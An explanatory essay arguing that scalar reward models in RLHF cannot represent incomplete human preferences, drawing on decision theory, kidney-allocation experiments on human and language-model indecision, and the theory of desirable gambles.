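# Partial preferences as an alternative to scalar reward models

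## What does a scalar reward model assume about preferences?

A scalar reward model is a learned function that gives each response of a language model one number, higher for responses that people like better. Developers use such functions to train assistants where no answer key exists: which explanation is clearer, how strongly to warn a user, what tone to take. The surrounding technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as the dominant part of preference fine-tuning, one of the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. (Where a program can check the result, as in mathematics, developers also train on the check itself.)

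A scalar reward model gives each response a single number, so for any two responses it either ranks one higher or ranks them equal, even when people decline to rank them. A model of partial preferences instead records the comparisons people endorse and leaves the other pairs unranked.

### From comparisons to a trained model

A scalar reward model is trained on comparison labels, for which an annotator (a person, or a model standing in for one) reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. Lambert describes a five-point scale with "tie" in the middle, and an eight-point scale from early RLHF work that has no middle, so every annotator must favor one response. Training then usually reduces the label to a single bit, with one response "chosen" and the other "rejected". Neither scale has an option for "I cannot compare these". An annotator who can't compare the responses will probably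 press "tie" on the five-point scale, and the data then look the same as if the two were equally good. Some statistical models handle ties, but a tie still ranks the responses as equal.

The Bradley–Terry model turns these labels into numbers. It assumes that each response y has a hidden strength r(y), and that the probability of an annotator preferring one response to another depends only on the difference:

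P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. To fit the rewards, developers take a language model, attach a small layer that outputs one number for a prompt and response, and adjust the parameters to make this loss small on average:

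loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and training raises its score relative to the rejected response's.

The reward model then serves as the target for a second round of training. The language model (the "policy", in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this process would drift towards odd text that happens to score well, because the reward model is reliable only near the responses it learned from. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

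maximise the average of r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

Here π(y) is the probability that the new model gives the response y, π₀(y) is its probability under the original model, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the original model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The policy that maximises the penalised objective satisfies r(y) = β · log(π(y) / π₀(y)), plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt, so developers can substitute this expression for the reward in the Bradley–Terry loss. DPO still uses a scalar reward, because the log-ratio is one number per response. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists DPO beside RLHF among the methods that assume a reward or utility function models human preferences well.

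### Where completeness enters

The usual theoretical licence for a single number is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns lotteries, meaning options that deliver various outcomes with stated probabilities, and it rests on four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or finds them equally good.
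- Transitivity: a person who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery, in the same proportion, into both options does not change which one the person prefers.

Someone who satisfies all four axioms behaves as if maximising the expected value of a utility function, which assigns one number to each outcome. The proof constructs this function by comparing each outcome X with a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The utility of X is the value of p at which the person considers the gamble exactly as good as X.

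Completeness guarantees that the person can compare X with the gamble at every value of p. Suppose instead that someone prefers X to the gamble when p is below 0.4, prefers the gamble when p is above 0.7, and has no view in between. X then corresponds to an interval of values of p, but the theorem needs a single value. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2020) measures incompleteness by the width of such an interval. For a money lottery, the interval is the range of sure sums that the person neither prefers to the lottery nor ranks below it. Under complete preferences the width is zero. The paper's opening example is a choice between two medical treatments, one expected to add 20 years at 70% quality of life and the other 15 years at 90%. A patient may well have no clear preference between them.

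Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves doubted the axiom. They allowed that it might be more realistic to admit cases where a person can neither say which of two options is better nor call them equally desirable. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) quotes a later passage in which von Neumann and Morgenstern found it "very dubious" that treating the axiom as valid was appropriate or even convenient. They still kept it. They thought that without it utility would become a many-dimensional vector, and they judged that theory more complicated and less satisfactory.

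Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel theory without this assumption. He called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. Like the others, it describes real people inaccurately, but he also found it hard to accept as a standard for rational people. Some choices are too hypothetical or too complex for an honest answer, and a person may have rough preferences between gambles without being willing to name an exact break-even point. In Aumann's theory, a preferred option still gets a higher utility, but an option with a higher utility is not necessarily preferred. One could read a reward model's scores the same way, in which case a user could not tell from the scores alone which differences reflect a preference.

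RLHF relies only loosely on the theorem. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert tells students that essentially none of its conditions hold in practice, because preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, can be intransitive, and have many dimensions that are reduced to one number. Better data can reduce drift and framing effects, but it can't make a scalar model represent incomplete preferences, because giving each option a single number leaves no pair unranked.

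### Equally good, or not comparable

For example, a user asks whether it is safe to take a second sleeping tablet tonight, and an annotator scores four responses on helpfulness and caution, where higher is better.

| Response | Helpfulness | Caution | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 1 | answers directly, with a brief warning |
| A+ | 4 | 2 | answers more clearly, with a fuller warning |
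| B | 1 | 3 | gives little information and urges a call to a pharmacist |
| C | 0 | 0 | misses the question |

Suppose the annotator endorses only comparisons by dominance, where one response beats another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Then A+ beats A, and A, A+ and B each beat C. B is unranked against both A and A+, because they are more helpful than B but less cautious.

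In order theory, a preorder is a transitive "at least as good as" relation in which every option is at least as good as itself. It need not rank every pair. Two options are indifferent if each is at least as good as the other, and incomparable if neither is. A partial order, such as the dominance ranking of the four responses, contains only "better than" comparisons. It is also transitive and may leave some pairs unranked.

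A partial order alone does not show whether two unranked options are indifferent or incomparable. Karni and Vierø use the other options to distinguish the two cases, and define two options as indifferent when exactly the same options beat both. A+ beats A but not B, so A and B are incomparable. Without A+, nothing would beat either of them, and the definition would call them indifferent.

A pair can also be unranked for two different reasons. The observer may not have asked about a preference the person has, or the person may have considered both options and found the values in conflict. Cailloux and Destercke call the first case absence of knowledge and the second knowledge of absence, and show that the distinction changes what an observer can infer. Suppose an observer knows that nothing beats option *a* among three options. If the person has a complete strict ranking and the observer only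 lacks data about it, *a* must be the best of the three. If the gaps belong to the preference itself, the observer can conclude only that neither of the others is better. Collecting more labels will fill the first kind of gap. In the second kind, an annotator who has to choose between A and B supplies a label that does not record a preference.

### The small-improvement test

A scalar reward model can't always represent an unranked pair by giving both responses the same reward. In the sleeping-tablet example, B is unranked against both A and A+, so equal rewards would require r(A) = r(B) and r(A+) = r(B), and therefore r(A) = r(A+). But A+ dominates A, so r(A+) must be larger than r(A), and no assignment of rewards meets all three conditions.

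When no scalar rewards can match all of the annotators' choices, minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss produces a compromise between them. Suppose annotators split evenly on A against B and on A+ against B, always choose A+ over A, and judge each pair equally often. The best-fitting rewards put B halfway between the other two. The fitted model predicts that A+ beats B 68% of the time, that B beats A 68% of the time, and that A+ beats A only 82% of the time. All three predictions are wrong, and the first two show a preference where the annotators were evenly split.

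Strict rewards avoid the contradiction at another price. Three complete rankings respect every dominance comparison, with B below A, between A and A+, or above A+. If the reward is a weighted average of the two scores, B comes below A when caution has less than half the weight, between them up to three quarters, and above A+ beyond that. No weight makes B tie with both. Choosing a weight means choosing an exchange rate between helpfulness and caution that the annotator never gave. (Keeping many such weightings at once, and ranking a pair only where all of them agree, is the idea behind multi-utility representations.)

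Philosophers call this pattern the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces it to a hint by the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954 and a version Duncan Luce published in 1958, which he credited to Howard Raiffa. In the best-known case, from Joseph Raz in 1986, a person chooses between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be.

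Philosophers dispute what the argument establishes. Ruth Chang, who named it, accepts that none of "better", "worse" and "equally good" applies in such cases, but she denies that the options are incomparable. She says they stand in a fourth relation, parity. For example, she argues that Mozart and Michelangelo can be compared in creativity, although neither is more creative and they are not equally creative. To support this, she imagines a series of ever worse sculptors, from Michelangelo down to one plainly less creative than Mozart. She holds that a small step on one dimension cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with everyone in the series, including Michelangelo. The dominance rule for the four responses violates this principle, because B beats a response scored (1,1) but is unranked against one scored (2,1). Boot rejects the fourth relation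 and agrees with Raz that the argument supports incomparability.

A rival view, associated with John Broome, is that these cases are only vague. Just as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald, it can be indeterminate whether the lawyer's career is better, worse or equally good. Broome's main argument relies on a principle about comparatives to which several philosophers have found counterexamples, though others defend the view because it needs no new relation. This view is the most favourable to a scalar reward model, because each of the three complete rankings would be one permissible way to make an unclear judgement precise. But nothing in the annotator's judgement would favour one of them, and training a reward model to a single ranking would hide that.

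Raleigh (2023), in *The argument from small improvement is a red herring*, raises a different objection. The argument counts against completeness only for someone who already has independent reason to trust transitivity more, since giving up transitivity would also solve the puzzle. This seems right as a point about rationality, but it does not defend scalar reward models. Numbers are both completely and transitively ordered, so one number per response cannot reproduce an annotator's judgements if they violate either axiom.

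### The case for the scalar

A scalar reward model may still be worth using even if it misdescribes some pairs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who argue against scalar rewards, concede that they are useful largely because they are compact. A list of comparisons takes a lot of space and is little help with responses that are not on it. A reward model can score new responses, and picking the best of 100 candidates takes 100 scores, whereas a full pairwise record would hold 4,950 comparisons. Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry form a useful approximation that often works well.

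A scalar reward is also convenient for optimisation, because the penalised objective above needs a quantity to maximise and a reward model provides one for every response. In the lecture, Lambert says that reducing preferences to rewards makes optimisation tractable but also causes many of the biases that RLHF cannot get rid of.

A scalar reward also always yields a decision. When a user asks about the second tablet, a system choosing between A+ and B sends the response with the higher reward, or picks one at random if they tie. Its preferences have no gaps, so it avoids the objection that someone could exploit such gaps to trade it into a loss (the "money pump"). The partial order ranks neither response above the other, but the user still needs an answer tonight.

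## What happens when people must choose between options they cannot rank?

Forced-choice labels do not show how often annotators would rather have declined. Researchers can estimate this by asking two groups the same questions and letting only one group decline. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues did this in *Indecision Modeling* (2020) with a hypothetical kidney allocation. Two patients need the one available kidney, and participants learn each patient's age, number of dependent children and alcohol consumption. As with the sleeping-tablet responses, one option is often better on one criterion and worse on another, and there is no predefined correct answer.

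### Dropping the coin flips, or splitting them

In Study 1, 62 people judged 15 pairs of patients and could either pick a patient or "flip a coin to decide who receives the kidney". Another 60 people judged the same pairs without the coin option. The patient with more votes in each pair, called the majority patient, was the same in both groups for all 15 pairs.

| Group | Majority patient | Minority patient | Coin |
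| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free to flip (62 people) | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| Forced to choose (60 people) | 751 | 149 | not offered |

The first group chose to flip a coin in 30% of its answers. An analyst could use those answers in two ways to predict how people would vote if they had to pick a patient. Dropping the coin votes gives the majority patient 581 of 655 votes, or 89%, and assumes that the people who flipped would have chosen just as the others did. Splitting each coin vote in half gives 718.5 of 930, or 77%, and assumes that they had no leaning at all. The group that had to pick a patient gave the majority patient 83%. McElfresh and colleagues reject both assumptions with a chi-squared test (p < 0.01 for each). The test treats all votes as independent although each person cast 15, so the p-values somewhat overstate the evidence.

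To reproduce the forced result, about 195 of the 275 coin votes, or 71%, would have to go to the majority patient. So people who flip the coin do seem to lean, but less strongly than people who choose. The leaning also seems to differ a lot between questions:

| Majority patient's share | Forced group | Coin votes dropped | Coin votes split | Share of coin votes needed to match the forced group |
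| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 15 questions | 83% | 89% | 77% | 71% |
| Question 1 | 63% | 86% | 71% | 32% |
| Question 10 | 90% | 81% | 64% | 97% |

On question 10, more than half of the first group flipped the coin, yet only 6 of the 60 people in the forced group chose the minority patient. Splitting the coin votes would have predicted a much closer result. On question 1, splitting the coin votes works better than dropping them. The numbers for each question are small and the last column is rough, but no fixed rule for handling coin votes works on both questions.

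This matters for a reward model because the Bradley–Terry rule turns vote shares into reward differences. Pooled over all questions, the forced votes correspond to a reward difference of 1.62, the votes without the coin to 2.06 and the split votes to 1.22. The winner is the same each time, but a model trained on the votes would learn a different strength of preference from each set.

Forced choices may not be the right measure of what people prefer. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. Participants who had to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most of those who could flip a coin instead did so. The forced choice brought out a leaning that most people did not want to decide who got the kidney. A model that records only the comparisons people endorse would leave this pair unranked,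 while a scalar reward model trained on forced choices would learn a clear preference.

### Five explanations of a coin flip

The choice between the two drinkers also doesn't fit well with a popular explanation of indecision, that people decline to choose when their values conflict. No values conflict here, since if drinking less counts in a patient's favor, the lighter drinker is better in that respect and no worse in any other.

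Study 2 tested this explanation against four others. Each participant judged 40 pairs of patients with randomly drawn ages (25 to 70), dependents (0 to 2) and drinks (1 to 5). One group could flip a coin and the other could not. After attention checks, 132 people remained in each group. The researchers then set aside 26 people from the first group who never flipped, leaving 106.

Each of the five models scores each possible answer. The probability of an answer is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each answer's score. In the formulas below, u(i) is the participant's utility for patient i, a weighted sum of the three features; uₙ(i) is the part that comes from feature n; and λ is a threshold fitted to each participant.

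| Model | The participant tends to flip when | Score for choosing i over j | Score for the coin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Min-δ | the patients are close in utility | u(i) − u(j) | λ |
| Max-δ | the patients are far apart in utility | u(i) − u(j) | 2·\|u(i) − u(j)\| − λ |
| Min-U | both patients have low utility | u(i) | λ |
| Max-U | both patients have high utility | u(i) | 2·min(u(i), u(j)) − λ |
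| Dom | neither patient dominates | the smallest uₙ(i) − uₙ(j) over the features | λ |

Dom, the conflict model, scores a patient by the feature on which that patient compares worst, so a patient with one serious disadvantage cannot win easily, even if their other features are good.

The researchers fitted each model to 20 of each participant's answers and tested it on the other 20. They added a standard logit model, random guessing and a small neural network for comparison. The table gives the number of participants for whom each model fitted best, and the median log-likelihood per answer on the test half (closer to zero is better).

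| Model | Best fit, free to flip (of 106) | Test fit | Best fit, forced (of 132) | Test fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Min-δ | 29 | −0.85 | 26 | −0.47 |
| Max-δ | 11 | −0.90 | 31 | −0.47 |
| Min-U | 8 | −0.88 | 1 | −0.56 |
| Max-U | 22 | −0.83 | 1 | −0.55 |
| Dom | 0 | −0.95 | 2 | −0.58 |
| Logit | 5 | −0.90 | 4 | −0.55 |
| Random | 1 | −1.10 | 6 | −0.69 |
| Neural network | 30 | −1.15 | 61 | −0.49 |

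(The paper is inconsistent about whether these ranks use the training or the test answers. Test answers seem more likely, because the neural network fitted its training answers almost perfectly and would otherwise have won nearly everywhere.)

No single model fitted every participant best. Among the five, Min-δ did best in the group that could flip, with Max-U not far behind. Min-δ is the closest to the usual idea that people decline when two options are about equally good. Max-δ fitted some participants best, although it is hard to see why people would decline when one patient is much better, as it assumes. The conflict model fitted nobody best in the group that could decline, and it was the worst of the five when the researchers fitted a single model to many voters' answers.

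The differences in fit are modest, though. A log-likelihood of −0.85 means the model typically assigned a probability of about 43% to the participant's actual answer, compared with 39% for Dom and 33% for guessing among three answers.

This counts against a strict conflict theory, on which people rank two options only when one dominates. If youth, sobriety and dependents all count in a patient's favor, dominance leaves about 59% of the random pairs in Study 2 unranked. Yet 26 of the 132 people never flipped the coin. Most people evidently will trade some criteria against others, and an annotation scheme that recorded only dominance would omit many comparisons that they endorse.

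The results do not rule out a milder conflict theory, in which a person accepts a range of weights for the criteria and declines to choose only when some of those weights favor one patient and some favor the other. If the range is narrow, this person would settle most trade-offs and decline the close ones, so their choices would look much like Min-δ's. McElfresh and colleagues did not fit such a model. Four of their five models use a single utility for each patient, so the study compares different reasons why someone with a complete ranking might decline, rather than comparing complete rankings with incomplete ones.

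Study 2 could not easily have used the small-improvement test, because the test needs matched pairs and the study drew its pairs at random. Choosing the coin is also ambiguous. People might choose it because they believe the patients have equal claims, because they think a lottery is the fair procedure, or because they don't want to be responsible for someone's death. None of these is the same as being unable to compare the patients, and someone who thinks a lottery is fairest has reached a definite view.

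### Do language models decline as people do?

Language models also serve as annotators, so it matters whether they decline to choose in the same cases as people. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave kidney questions from the same line of research to nine models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. When the models could flip a coin, they almost never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped most often, but still much less than people did. The study also replaced the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". The wording affected Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but indecision stayed rare with every wording.

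The models were also more uniform than people when they had to choose. People picked the less popular patient in 17% of their answers. The models in the same comparison did so in 0.2% to 6% of theirs, even though the researchers sampled each model 60 times.

Fine-tuning changed how often models declined, but did less for when they declined. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller open models on the Study 2 answers, using 30 answers from each of 132 people and testing on the remaining 10. Before training, none of the four ever flipped the coin. Afterwards they flipped in a substantial share of cases, and they predicted people's answers better:

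| Model | Accuracy before, coin allowed | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41% | 56% |

But more than 60% of their coin flips fell on cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. If people flip on about 30% of pairs, as in Study 1, a model that flipped at random would be wrong on about 70% of its flips, so these flips may be only slightly better than chance. Part of the problem is probably that the prompt described the patients but not the person choosing, and people differ in how readily they flip. A small neural network trained only on these data reached 67%, so there may not have been much more to learn from the patients' features.

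In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 newer models on a kidney choice in which Patient B had harmed their own health, for example by drinking or smoking. The models defaulted to random allocation, while most people gave the kidney to Patient A. Reasoning at length before answering, if anything, made the models more likely to choose random allocation. The two studies describe the patients and word the random option differently, and either difference may explain why their results differ. The models mostly agreed with people that Patient B was responsible for the behavior, but they also endorsed the view that allocating the kidney on that basis would be unfair. Random allocation here seems to reflect a principle about fairness, so it is again a poor measure of incomparability.

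How often a model declines to choose depends heavily on the choice it faces and on what the option to decline is called. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare abstract values such as privacy and truthfulness, and allowed "Equal Preference" and "Depends" as answers. The models gave one of these neutral answers 48% to 100% of the time. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), six models could hand a decision over instead of making it. They handed over 68% to 100% of the dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a set of questions about whom a self-driving car should spare.

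Most tests force a choice, which can change the results. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that GPT-4o ranks human lives by nationality on a scale without a midpoint, but values them equally when the scale has a neutral answer. However, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) reports that adding a "Skip" option to tests of social bias rarely moved models' remaining answers by more than 5 percentage points. Dropping the skipped answers would have been roughly right in those tests, unlike in the human kidney data. Mahajan and colleagues found a result more useful for training. When they ignored the abstract comparisons on which a model had given a neutral answer, the ranking from the remaining comparisons predicted its forced choices in concrete dilemmas much better. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. Allowing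 neutral answers in the dilemmas as well pushed the correlation to around zero for many models, because too few definite choices were left to rank the values.

A model annotator can also fail to recognize that a pair is unranked. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model OSS-120B on what follows from sets of stated preferences. When neither of two bundles of items dominated the other, all four models nearly always ranked them anyway by comparing the best item in each, even when one bundle held a single item and the other held 20. On partial orders, Claude and Gemini often failed to recognize that a pair was incomparable, and sometimes ranked it by counting how many options each item beat. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B searched too little and called pairs incomparable when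 a chain of stated comparisons connected them. Adding "there is not enough information to decide" as an answer option helped Gemini, but led Claude to choose it even where the preferences settled the question.

Preference training may be one cause of this decisiveness. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) finds that newer and larger models, such as GPT-5.1, are more decisive on each moral scenario than early ones such as Llama 2 7B, and suggests that RLHF and DPO penalize non-committal answers. This is plausible, since a model trained on labels that always pick a winner sees no examples of appropriately declining to choose, but the comparison does not separate the effect of training from the effects of model size and age.

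### Asking the same question ten times

If people have no settled ranking of two options, they may answer differently when asked again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this over ten sessions in two weeks. In each session, participants answered 60 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney, and they could not decline to choose. The larger study analyzed 52 people who had answered at least half of the questions. Six pairs of patients came back twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled.

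Almost everyone agreed on three of these pairs, where the average participant gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. The other three pairs divided people. In one of them, Patient A would gain 25 years of life, had two elderly dependents and was of normal weight. Patient B would gain 20 years, had one dependent and was overweight, but had waited two years longer and would be able to work 30 hours a week instead of 10. People gave their usual answer 86% to 88% of the time on these contested pairs. Of the 52 participants, 47 changed their answer on at least one of the six pairs. In a smaller study by the same researchers, with 19 people and four features, participants changed their answers less often.

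Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each participant. On the contested pairs, the best predictor of inconsistency was the gap between the two patients' fitted scores, and people wavered more when the gap was smaller (a rank correlation of 0.54 between stability and the size of the gap). Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency, because on these pairs people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, about 11 to 14 seconds on average against 9 to 10. The number of differences between the patients does not explain it either, because one of the stable pairs also differed on all five features.

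People's inconsistency also affects models of their preferences. The researchers trained a separate logistic regression on each session, and two models of the same person agreed on 83% of all possible pairs. Models trained on a simulated person who applied one fixed rule agreed on 89%. So most of the disagreement comes from learning from only one session of answers, and the remaining 6 points or so suggest that people decided differently on different days.

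### How fixed values can produce noisy answers

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that noise in choices can come from a person who makes no mistakes about what they value. This noise is usually explained as mistakes by a person who has one true ranking. The Bradley–Terry model suits that explanation well because it allows more reversals when two rewards are close.

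Suppose the person has two fixed utilities, u₁ and u₂, and ranks two options only when both utilities agree. When someone forces a choice between x and y, the person combines the two with a weight w and picks the option with the higher value of

w·u₁ + (1 − w)·u₂.

The utilities never change, but the person has no settled exchange rate between them, so w varies a little each time. Benavoli and colleagues draw w from a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, with mean t and strength s. The larger s is, the less w varies.

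Let d₁ = u₁(x) − u₁(y) and d₂ = u₂(x) − u₂(y) be x's advantage on each utility. The person chooses x when w·d₁ + (1 − w)·d₂ is positive. Written as d₂ + w·(d₁ − d₂), this quantity contains only one random term, w, so its average and spread are easy to read off:

- The average is t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂.
- The standard deviation is τ·|d₁ − d₂|, where τ is the standard deviation of w, and τ² is approximately t(1 − t)/s when s is large.

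For large s the Beta distribution is close to a normal distribution, so the probability of choosing x is approximately

P(x chosen over y) ≈ Φ( (t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂) / (τ·|d₁ − d₂|) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This is Lemma 4 of the paper. An observer would see someone who maximizes a single utility, t·u₁ + (1 − t)·u₂, with random errors. But the size of the errors depends on the pair. It grows with |d₁ − d₂|, which is large when the two utilities pull in opposite directions. If x has the same advantage on both utilities, the weight makes no difference and the noise disappears.

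For the sleeping-tablet responses, let u₁ be helpfulness and u₂ caution, and suppose A scores (3, 1), A+ scores (4, 2) and B scores (1, 3). With a mean weight of 1/2 and a strength of 20, τ is about 0.11.

| Pair | d₁ | d₂ | Average advantage | Standard deviation | First response chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A against B | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0.45 | 50% |
| A+ against B | 3 | −1 | 1 | 0.45 | 99% |
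| A+ against A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The annotator regards B as incomparable with both A and A+, but the forced answers look almost exactly like those of someone who finds A and B equally good and prefers A+ to both. A scalar reward model would fit those answers easily, and its fit would not show that the annotator had declined to rank A+ against B.

If A gains only 0.1 on each criterion, the improved response still beats A every time but beats B only about 59% of the time. No Bradley–Terry model can match this, because when A and B have equal rewards, the improved response must beat both equally often. A+ also beats B less often when w varies more, winning only 75% of the time if w is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Annotators would split evenly on both A against B and A+ against B only if their weights on helpfulness never fell between 1/4 and 1/2. This could happen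 in a population with one camp devoted to caution and another to helpfulness, but not with a single annotator whose weight wavers around a middle value.

The lemma also suggests why neither way of treating the coin votes worked. A person who declines to choose because of a conflict can still lean toward either option when forced to choose, since the average advantage need not be zero. Splitting the votes is right only when that average is zero, and the leaning will differ from question to question.

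Benavoli and colleagues conclude that current alignment procedure is "flawed from the start" because it makes annotators choose between options they cannot compare. They draw out the consequences in an assistance game, a model of a machine that must learn what a person wants. Their conclusion seems too strong. The lemma shows what would follow if people resolved conflicts using a weight that varies, but not that they do. Even if they do, forced labels still carry information about the average weight, which may be a reasonable compromise when a system has to answer. But the labels don't distinguish trade-offs the annotator endorses from those made only because the question required a choice.

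The kidney data are consistent with the lemma but don't confirm it. Boerstler and colleagues found that people reversed their choices most often on pairs with serious trade-offs, as the lemma predicts. But those pairs were also the closest calls, and Bradley–Terry predicts more reversals there too. To tell the two accounts apart, a researcher could repeat two pairs with the same average gap, one with a trade-off and one where a single patient is better on everything. Bradley–Terry predicts equally frequent reversals on both, while shifts in how a person weighs the patients' attributes can reverse only the choice with the trade-off.

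## What makes a set of partial preferences coherent?

An annotator who may leave pairs unranked can still contradict themselves, and their answers can imply comparisons they never stated. The theory of desirability provides a way to detect these contradictions and derive the implied comparisons, which a model of partial preferences needs. The theory starts from bets with numerical payoffs and derives preferences, probabilities and utilities from them. Annotators compare texts rather than bets, so only part of the theory carries over to language models.

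### Accepting and refusing gambles

A gamble is a payoff that depends on an unknown state. If the state is the result of a coin toss, (3, −2) is the gamble that pays 3 on heads and loses 2 on tails. Payoffs are in units of utility, so 6 is worth exactly twice as much to a person as 3. The person lists the gambles they accept, meaning those they strictly prefer to doing nothing. Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, trace this approach to Peter Williams. Bruno de Finetti had earlier asked people for a fair price for every gamble, which leaves no room for being undecided.

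A set of accepted gambles is coherent if it satisfies four axioms:

- Gains: it contains every gamble that can win in some state and cannot lose in any.
- No zero: it does not contain the gamble that pays 0 in every state, because nobody strictly prefers doing nothing to doing nothing.
- Scaling: if it contains f, it contains λf for every λ > 0.
- Addition: if it contains f and g, it contains f + g.

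Together, the four axioms rule out accepting any gamble that can lose and can never win, although none of them mentions losses. Suppose someone accepts (−1, 0). By the gains axiom they also accept (1, 0), so by addition they accept (0, 0), which the no-zero axiom forbids. *Nonlinear desirability theory* (Miranda and Zaffalon, 2022) distinguishes a partial loss like this one from a sure loss, which loses in every state and which the axioms also exclude.

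With two states, heads and tails, each gamble is a point whose horizontal coordinate is its payoff on heads and whose vertical coordinate is its payoff on tails. The accepted gambles form a wedge with its tip at the origin. The wedge includes the top-right quarter, where nothing is lost, and none of the bottom-left quarter. It contains the whole ray from the origin through any of its points, because accepted gambles can be scaled, and everything between any two such rays, because accepted gambles can be added. Its angle cannot exceed 180 degrees, because it would then contain two opposite gambles that add up to zero. The same shape in any number of dimensions is called a convex cone.

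Suppose someone thinks the probability of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and accepts a gamble only if its average payoff is positive at both ends of that range. The wedge of gambles they accept has edges through (3, −2) and (−2, 3). They accept (2, −1), whose average payoff is 0.2 at one end and 0.8 at the other. They refuse both (4, −3), whose average payoffs are −0.2 and 1.2, and the opposite gamble, (−4, 3). They would buy a ticket that pays 1 on heads at any price below 0.40 and sell it at any price above 0.60, but do neither in between. Someone who is certain that the probability is 0.5 has a wedge that covers half the plane, and is undecided only about gambles on its edge.

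### From gambles to preferences

Preferring one option to another means accepting the difference between their payoffs as a gamble. De Bock and De Cooman (2018), in *A Desirability-Based Axiomatisation for Coherent Choice Functions*, explain this as a trade. A person prefers u to v if they would give up v to get u, which changes their payoff by u − v. If u has payoffs (3, 3) and v has payoffs (1, 4), the change is (2, −1). The person with the 0.4 to 0.6 range accepts that gamble, so they prefer u to v.

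Transitivity then follows without a separate axiom, because anyone who accepts u − v and v − w must also accept their sum, u − w. The rule also has a stronger consequence, that only differences matter. Anyone who prefers (3, 3) to (1, 4) must also prefer (12, 10) to (10, 11), because the difference is (2, −1) in both cases.

Zaffalon and Miranda show that the usual theory of incomplete preferences between lotteries has the same geometry. If a strict preference is transitive and satisfies independence, all positive multiples of the differences between preferred and less preferred lotteries form a convex cone. Each such preference has its own cone, so results about these cones also apply to the preferences.

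### What two judgements imply

The natural extension of a list of accepted gambles contains every gamble that accepting the list commits the person to. It consists of the listed gambles, all gambles that can win and cannot lose, and every gamble formed by adding these together or scaling them by positive numbers. If the list is consistent, the natural extension is the smallest coherent set that contains the list. Every other such set includes it, so none of its gambles depend on a guess about the person's other views.

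For example, a person bets on a race between three runners and accepts the gambles f and g:

| Gamble | Red wins | Green wins | Blue wins | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f | 2 | −1 | 0 | stated |
| g | 0 | 2 | −1 | stated |
| h | 4 | 0 | −1 | implied |
| k | 1 | 0 | −1 | open |

The person must accept h because h = 2f + g, though neither f nor g alone implies it. They therefore prefer an option paying (5, 2, 1) to one paying (1, 2, 2), although nobody asked them about either option.

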